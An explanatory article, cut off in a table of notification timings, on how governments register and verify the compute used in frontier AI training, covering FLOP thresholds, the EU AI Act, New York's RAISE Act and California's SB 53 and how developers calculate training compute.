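# Registering and attesting compute use in AI training

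## What does it mean to register or attest AI training compute?

Compute registration is a form of AI regulation in which a developer files information about its largest training projects with a public authority. It goes with attestation, in which the developer signs a statement about how it used its computing power. The authority may check the statement or take it on trust. Both ideas rely on the fact that building the most capable AI systems takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which can be counted. European Union law already sets a threshold on that count. Researchers have proposed going further, with permits for training and hardware that keeps a signed log of its own use.

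### Training runs and FLOP

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output the system gives for any input. To train a model, software passes data through it, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats, usually on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A *training run* is a continuous or planned series of computations that sets a model's parameters. The word "planned" covers cases where a developer stops a run, repairs something and resumes from a saved copy. A rule that counted each stretch separately would let one large run pass as several small ones.

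*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers quote operations per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed. "Compute" can also mean the hardware itself. Both senses come up in regulation, since a filing about a training run concerns the number of operations and a filing about a data centre concerns the hardware.

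A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days.

### Why regulators count compute

A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Its main advantage is that a regulator can attach duties to a training run before the model exists, whereas tests of what a model can do require a model to test. This is possible because developers have to book chips in advance, so they work out the run's compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data.

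A high compute threshold also covers companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and exempts universities and small firms, because training above it is so expensive. Pistillo and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and an outside estimate of $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including some with less money, which is why California legislators added a $100 million cost condition to a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

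The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, bases much of its case for focusing on compute on the fact that compute is physical. Anyone with access can copy data or an algorithm, but a large training run needs a building full of specialised processors. Inspectors can find the building, and suppliers can withhold the processors. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

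Compute is also a number that can, in principle, be compared across different hardware. But the industry has no standard for measuring and reporting it, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so two honest developers could report different totals for much the same work.

### Why compute is only a proxy

Regulators count the operations used in training because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous if they are misused or malfunction. Both relationships are loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that compute, which is one step further removed, is a very imperfect one.

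Pistillo and colleagues give several ways in which the links break:

- Abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers scale up, so a total just under the threshold is no guarantee of a tame model.
- Further work after the main run, such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on selected data), can improve a model dramatically for a small fraction of the compute, and many counts leave it out.
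- Specialised models can be dangerous at low compute. The worry is mostly about biological design tools, which could help design a pathogen as well as a drug. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and changed its field, took a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed number ages. Some researchers would count "effective compute", adjusted for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it.

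A developer can also exploit the gap on purpose, for instance by training several models that each fall below the threshold and combining their outputs.

These defects are serious if compute is used to measure danger, but tolerable if it is only used to select models for further review. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures later in the review. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A registration requirement can rely on an imperfect proxy, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. A power to forbid training needs a much better one, and would be hard to defend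 if the authority considered only the operation count. A charge that rises with compute has a milder version of the same problem, because developers pay it whether or not their training is dangerous.

### What goes on the register

*Registration* means filing required facts with an authority that has no general power to refuse. Proposals differ on what these facts should describe, and the term covers at least four kinds of entry.

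| Entry | Who files | Typical contents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The developer | Identity, responsible people, contact point | Whether the company is training anything |
| Model | The developer | Total training compute, test results | Often filed when training is already over |
| Run | The developer, ideally beforehand | Planned compute, dates, number and type of chips, location | What happens to the model afterwards |
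| Cluster (a linked group of chips) | The data centre's operator, or the state where it stands | Location, size, large users | What each user computed |

The entries do not correspond one to one. A company may conduct dozens of runs and abandon some of them. A model may come out of one long run and several shorter ones, and a cluster may serve many customers in a month. A register of models alone would therefore miss a very large run if the developer kept the resulting model private or discarded it. A register of companies alone would give an inspector little more than each company's address.

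Much of the value comes from comparing two kinds of entry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider (the company that rents out the chips) confirms that notice before granting access to a large cluster. The developer's filing about a run then has to agree with what the provider knows.

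### Who attests

An *attestation* is a signed statement about how someone used compute. Its credibility depends on who or what signed it and what evidence supports it. *Verification* is checking that statement against evidence that the developer does not fully control. Writers often conflate the two. The UN board, for example, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

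The simplest attestation is a statement signed by the developer. The developer knows more about the training run than anyone else, but also has the most to gain from reporting a false number. The signature still has some value because it identifies a person or company that an authority can punish for lying.

A third party's record is harder to falsify than a developer's own. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and Pistillo and colleagues note that an authority could calculate a run's total operations from those bills. A *know-your-customer check*, which requires a cloud provider to establish who is renting large amounts of compute, would identify the customer behind each bill. A developer that trains in its own data centre receives no such bill, so the outside record has to come from somewhere else, perhaps an auditor or the firm that sold the chips.

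The remaining source is a machine. Some recent AI chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran. Engineers could also fit existing hardware with tamper-detecting power meters or bandwidth monitors that sign their own readings. A machine has no motive to lie, but a signature shows only which device produced a reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, not that the device was reliable. The UN board notes that a power meter does not show what the chips were computing, and that the protection in current chips would probably not hold against every state-level attacker. Its experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could build dedicated mechanisms that rival states could rely on. Some estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it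 was impossible.

### The two tasks of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. One is to show that declarations of compute use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules. The other is to show that no large undeclared uses exist.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 AI chips for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. A developer declares a single training run that used 12 million of them. To check the declaration, an inspector needs evidence that the run used that much compute, with the data and code the developer described, and that it produced the model on file. If the rules also require safety tests, the inspector needs evidence that someone ran them on that model and reported the results correctly. Even if the inspector confirms all of this, someone could have used the remaining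 9.6 million chip-hours to train a second, undeclared model.

To find that second model, inspectors have to match every large block of time on a known cluster to a declared use. A model could also be trained on a cluster that appears on no list, or on many smaller groups of chips working together over a network. A register of runs gives inspectors declarations to check for accuracy, and a register of clusters gives them a total to reconcile with the declared uses. Neither register contains a hidden data centre, so inspectors have to search for one using outside evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images or information from an employee.

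Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually do all of this for uses that involve thousands of chips over several months, by combining several independent methods that back each other up. Their report is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. It draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and it says that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. It also considers a hard case, in which a state is determined to hide what it is doing. A domestic regulator with a legal right to enter buildings and demand documents starts from a better position. In either setting, a successful check shows only that a developer kept to a technical rule, such as a cap on operations. The rule itself may not reduce danger, because the number of operations is only a loose proxy for it.

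### Three designs

**Registration backed by penalties.** The developer must file specified information about its company, model, training run or cluster, and may then proceed without waiting for approval. It has a reason to comply because a late, false or missing filing can lead to a fine or other sanction.

A **training licence** is permission that a developer must obtain before starting a training run. The authority can refuse or withdraw it. Developers have reason to comply because training without a licence is unlawful and chip owners may have to turn away unlicensed customers.

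Under a **refundable charge or credit**, the developer gets its own money back or receives a payment from the state once it produces an acceptable attestation of how it used its compute. The money is its reason to comply, so the scheme depends on the sum exceeding the cost and inconvenience of claiming it.

A training licence, which is a legal permission, is easy to confuse with what engineers call a *chip licence*, a signed digital file that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. A government could adopt either one without the other.

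"Refundable" is more confusing, because it describes two opposite flows of money. A refundable *charge*, also called a deposit-refund scheme, works like the deposit on a bottle. Suppose a developer pays a $10 million charge on its compute before training, which it forfeits unless it later shows compliance. If it does, it gets the money back and has lost only the use of it in the meantime and the cost of the paperwork.

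A refundable *credit*, a term from tax law, pays out even to a company that owes little or no tax, which matters for a developer that is still making losses. If the developer earns a credit of $10 million and owes $4 million in tax, the credit cancels the tax bill and the treasury pays the other $6 million in cash. An ordinary credit would only cancel the $4 million. The money comes from the public, and a developer that never applies is no worse off than before the scheme existed. The deposit therefore puts more pressure on a developer tempted to hide a run than the credit does, provided that someone collects the deposit at a point the developer cannot avoid, such as the sale of the chips or the cloud bill.

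### The 2026 calls for pacing tools

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, without specifying what the tools should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). That autumn Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators have employee-like access to each company. In November he called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.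 Such rules would require someone to establish what each company had trained and whether it had trained anything else.

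## What do laws already require developers to register?

Current laws require developers to disclose information about their companies and models, but very little about individual training runs. The European Union requires developers to give notice when a model's training compute crosses a threshold. New York requires them to state who owns the company and name a contact there. California has no register and relies mostly on what developers publish. A US federal scheme came closer to a register of runs, but it ended in January 2025, before its main rule took effect.

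### The US reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on models and computing clusters. Companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations were to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster was to report its location and total computing power.

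A cluster counted as large if its chips sat in one data centre, shared a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second together. That is roughly 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. Chips run below their theoretical speed in training, and at 40% of it such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would need about 290 days. It would fall below the cluster threshold, but the developer would still have to report the run.

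The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey companies about industrial capacity relevant to defence. After a pilot survey, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that it already had or planned within the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for another seven quarters. The Bureau could also demand records under the 1950 law, which punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An AI company could easily pay the fine, but the prison term could fall on an executive and would be a serious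 penalty.

The proposal would have given one agency advance notice of training runs and a list of the clusters able to carry them out, so the agency could have checked one against the other. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, the law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. This was the figure when the Act was adopted in 2024, and the European Commission can change it through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) as hardware and algorithms improve.

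Under Article 52, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known" that it will. A developer that has planned its compute can know this well before training ends, so the duty can arise during the run. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute figure. The provider must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, on the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute, training time and energy use.

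With its notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. Developers can therefore overturn a classification based on compute, which partly answers the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for risk.

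Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that its provider has not notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

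The Act's weak point is that its duties depend on a model's link to the market. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, a provider's duties should not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that trains a model far above 10^25 FLOP and keeps it for its own researchers may therefore have nothing to notify.

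### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the first of these laws to create a register naming the companies behind the largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendments adopted California's two thresholds. The full text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous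 calendar year.

Because of the revenue condition, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to register. It would still have to publish a basic report on any model it released and report critical safety incidents. But the Attorney General's penalties under the Act apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face them if it failed to do either.

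Section 1428, which stands on its own in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains the registration duty. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
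- the address of its head office and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only holders of 50% or more;
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries.

Nothing on this list describes a model or a training run, so a company could start a run ten times larger than any before it without having to update the statement on file. It has to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially, so the sale of a large stake may well require a new filing.

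In the terms used earlier, the section requires registration of a company rather than a licence. A company may not operate until it has filed, but the office has no power under the section to reject a complete statement. The listed contents would also give it no grounds to do so, since a careless developer can list its shareholders as well as a careful one can.

The office could make the register more useful by adding questions about planned runs, chips or total compute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting duties that would help safety and transparency. On a natural reading, the office could add these questions without a new law, although a developer might argue in court that this goes beyond what the legislature intended.

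### Enforcing the New York register

The Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, runs the register through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The department said DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

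A company that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year without filing would cost $365,000 in penalties, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is more than 1,600 times that amount. The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

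The Attorney General can seek much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. A missing disclosure statement arguably falls under those words, and the penalty in section 1428 applies in addition to any other. But lawyers have so far treated the two as distinct enforcement provisions, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* does. The state has not settled the matter either. When the portal opened, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers. The Act does not mention a court order to stop an unregistered company from training, though its opening prohibition might suggest that remedy.

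The law also gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a data centre or audit a filing. The office must review the safety incidents that developers report and publish a list of companies that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the companies known to sell very large models, which makes it hard for a famous developer to stay off the register. But this comparison would not expose a company that nobody knows is training at that scale.

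Two other bodies could provide some of the missing scrutiny. EconoTimes reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. A new research centre at Binghamton University, a state university, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Hochul had announced the centre in January with $55 million in donations and capital. Both bodies will work mainly from what companies have published or reported.

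### What else New York developers must file

The RAISE Act's other duties require developers to disclose more about their models than the register does. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Act defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The report does not have to include the amount of training compute, even though compute determines whether the duty applies. Developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. The National Law Review advises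 companies to record their computing assumptions in an internal memorandum, which the Act does not require them to send to anyone.

Large developers must also maintain and follow a public safety framework. Every three months, they must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The department's current guidance makes each summary due 30 days after the quarter ends, though a developer can agree on another reasonable schedule with the office. Of the documents New York will receive, these confidential summaries come closest to showing what a company has trained but not released. They can show this only if the company has started using the model, assessed the risk and described it candidly. They need not cover a model that is still in training or one that the company has finished and set aside.

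A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later request that version, and an employee who knows it could say whether the public one was honest.

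### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds as New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 operations and $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers in California also send summaries of internal-use risk to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

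California has no counterpart to section 1428. A company becomes subject to SB 53 by training a large enough model, and it does not have to file a statement identifying itself. The state learns of a developer from the developer's own publications and reports, or from the press. California also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which may do more to expose an unreported model than any self-reported filing.

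Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. The audits are a real step towards verification, but how much they verify about compute use depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor could check whether a developer followed its safety framework on a released model without asking how many other models the company trained that year. Reconciling the company's chip-hours with its list of models would reveal much more, but would require access to very different records.

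### Federal proposals and China's filing system

Mondaq points out that New York's RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's push for one federal framework to replace differing state laws. For incident reports, DIGIT can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but the Act has no such provision for the disclosure statement. A developer that had filed with a federal register would still have to file in New York, unless Congress overrode the state law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is a licensing proposal because developers could not release a model without taking part in a federal testing programme.

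China has required filings for longer than any of these governments, but the filings do not involve compute. Rules in force since March 2022 apply to recommendation algorithms and similar services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file their name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the regulator can also suspend parts of a service. Measures of August 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services that can influence the public in these ways, and added a security assessment. In practice, officials review such services before launch, so the filing works much like an approval. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a large private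 training run does not appear in the filings.

| Regime | Who files | Trigger | Main contents | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Developers and cluster owners | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second, current or planned within six months | Planned runs, clusters, security, test results | Commerce Department, through follow-up questions and demands for records | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
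| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Provider of the model | 10^25 FLOP reached or known to be coming | Evidence that the model meets the condition; possible counter-arguments | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, section 1428 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | DIGIT; no express inspection power | $1,000 a day, possibly more through the Attorney General |
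| California SB 53 | No registration; developers publish and report | Release of a model, a safety incident, or the end of a quarter | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries | Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China, algorithm filing | Provider of a public service | Launch of a service that can influence opinion | Provider, type of service and algorithm, self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension |

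### A proposal for a minimal model registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller design, in which each national government would keep a confidential database of its most capable models. The registry would involve no licence or mandatory safety standards, and would consist mostly of facts that developers already have. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public and confirm or update the entry twice a year. To save work, it could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable in each important respect.

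Their list covers far more than New York's. It includes basic facts about the company, the model's size and general architecture, the compute used in training and afterwards, the amount and origin of the data, the hardware, the security measures, the results of any tests, and the methods for monitoring the model after release. An authority with these facts could compare the reported compute with the hardware and the model's size, and ask questions if they were inconsistent.

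McKernon and colleagues base their case for the registry largely on other industries. They begin with ordinary company registration, in which a company names someone to receive legal papers so that others can sue it. New York's contacts and ownership lists serve much the same purpose. Registers for dangerous products require more. Chemical suppliers in the EU must register substances that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, provide safety data, and get special authorisation for substances of high concern. American laboratories that handle listed pathogens and toxins must report which ones they hold and who has access, and the government confirms this with inspections and background checks. These examples support the claim that registration is a normal duty, but they also weaken the case for a minimal version, because registers for serious hazards tend to come with inspectors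 or a power to refuse. McKernon and colleagues leave out the power to refuse.

Under the proposal, customers would help enforce the registry. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. Developers would also face fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. Relying on customers provides many enforcers at little expense, and a percentage fine grows with the company, unlike New York's fine of $1,000 a day. But customer checks work only for models that have customers. A developer that used a powerful model solely to speed up its own research would lose no sales by leaving it unregistered. It would also break no rule, since the proposal requires registration only before public deployment.

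## How is a training run measured, and when should it be registered?

Most of these duties depend on a compute total that developers calculate themselves. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which work to count and how firm a plan must be before the developer registers it.

### Two formulas for training compute

One formula starts from the model's design. For a *dense* model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, it is:

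training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model processes, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and their developers count only the parameters in use.

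The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on the chip's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the chips achieve. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% in language-model training, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data or for earlier steps to finish.

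For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the cluster would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the run in roughly 68 days.

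The total is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 38% of the 10^26 threshold in New York and California. At this rate, the cluster would pass the EU threshold on the 18th day and reach the New York and California threshold after about 179 days.

The hardware estimate is very sensitive to utilisation. Someone who knew about the chips and the 68 days, but could only narrow utilisation to between 20% and 60%, would estimate the total at between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

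### Why the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

The design formula leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. For Llama, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7% more. The hardware formula can produce larger errors. It includes everything the chips did, even work that a regulator would not count, such as repeating a calculation to save memory. It also depends on numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that uses the wrong peak speed roughly doubles or halves its estimate. A developer using the formula before the run must also forecast utilisation.

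These errors do not matter for a run at four times the threshold. But if a developer estimates its run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, the other formula might give as much as 1.8 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer choose any method it believes to be accurate within 30%, so an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could correspond to a true total of 1.17 × 10^25. A developer that believes it is below the threshold has no duty to submit its estimate, so the Commission would see the figure only if it asked for the technical documentation. An authority could sensibly ask for the calculation behind any total above about half the threshold.

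Erben and colleagues would instead require both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. Having both would also help an authority test a declaration. Their main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), but an annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For a run with estimates of 1.4 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean is about 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean about 9.8 × 10^24. Only the geometric mean would put the developer over the EU threshold, so a regulation would have to specify which mean applies.

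### What counts towards the total

The Llama figure covers only pre-training, the long main run on a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further, often on material that other models have produced, and the rules differ on how much of the compute for this later work they must add to the total.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers count, by default, any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or uses the model's current state to produce input for those updates. The European Commission goes further and asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Its guidelines are not binding on developers, but it will base its enforcement on them.

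New York's wording is much shorter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a nearly verbatim copy of California's. The California text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same sentence and the same 10^26 threshold.

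| Type of work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | New York and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Merging models | Count a shared base once and add each separate branch | Count the training of all the merged parameters | Not mentioned |
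| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out if only the staff learned from them | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than making the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time.

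By one estimate, one kind of fine-tuning added about 1% to Llama's total compute, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve its reasoning. Cooley points out that these later stages could push a model over the threshold when its main run did not. For example, a developer whose main run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross 10^26 if a later stage used just over 10^25 FLOP.

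A company may also fine-tune a model that someone else built. New York and California define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, this does not cover a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

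**Synthetic data**, which is training material generated by a model, produces the widest disagreement. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. If the generating model is as large as the one in training and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, more than three times what it takes to train on.

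The European Commission would count all of that, including the discarded tokens, unless the data are public. Erben and colleagues would usually count none of it, because other developers could reuse the data and an auditor could rarely tell which model generated them. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, since one of its recitals lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The American laws do not settle the question, and a developer could argue that preparing data is not part of a training run.

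In **distillation**, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but Cooley reports that the amendments removed that clause. A developer could therefore use most of its compute to train a teacher, then release a student that took little compute to train. New York would still cover the developer if training the teacher took more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU might not cover the developer if the teacher never reached the market. However, the European Commission treats later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, so it might regard the teacher and student as a single model.

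Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters or building them into a larger model. If a developer combines ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture of experts, the Commission's approach would count about 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would make an exception here and count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, because they expect the merged model to reuse existing abilities rather than gain new ones. They concede that a developer could use this exception to hide compute.

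**Abandoned runs.** Erben and colleagues and the European Commission would both leave a failed experiment out of a later model's total if it only taught the staff something. But if the developer resumes training from the failed run's parameters, that run's compute counts. New York's law, in the text published by the State Senate, applies once training has started, so it probably covers a developer that planned a run above 10^26 FLOP and stopped halfway.

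To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller techniques that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the authority asks about them. This generous allowance is about the size of DeepSeek's whole reasoning stage. A developer that left nearly 20% out of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run would report about 9.6 × 10^24 and fall below the EU threshold.

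### When to register a run

As the start of a training run approaches, the developer becomes more certain of the run's size, but the authority has less time to prepare. Erben and colleagues identify six moments at which a developer could give notice.

| Moment | Typical timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it could have | Very high uncertainty |
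| Model design | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate number of parameters and amount of data | Compute estimate still rough |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design | Method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the authority |
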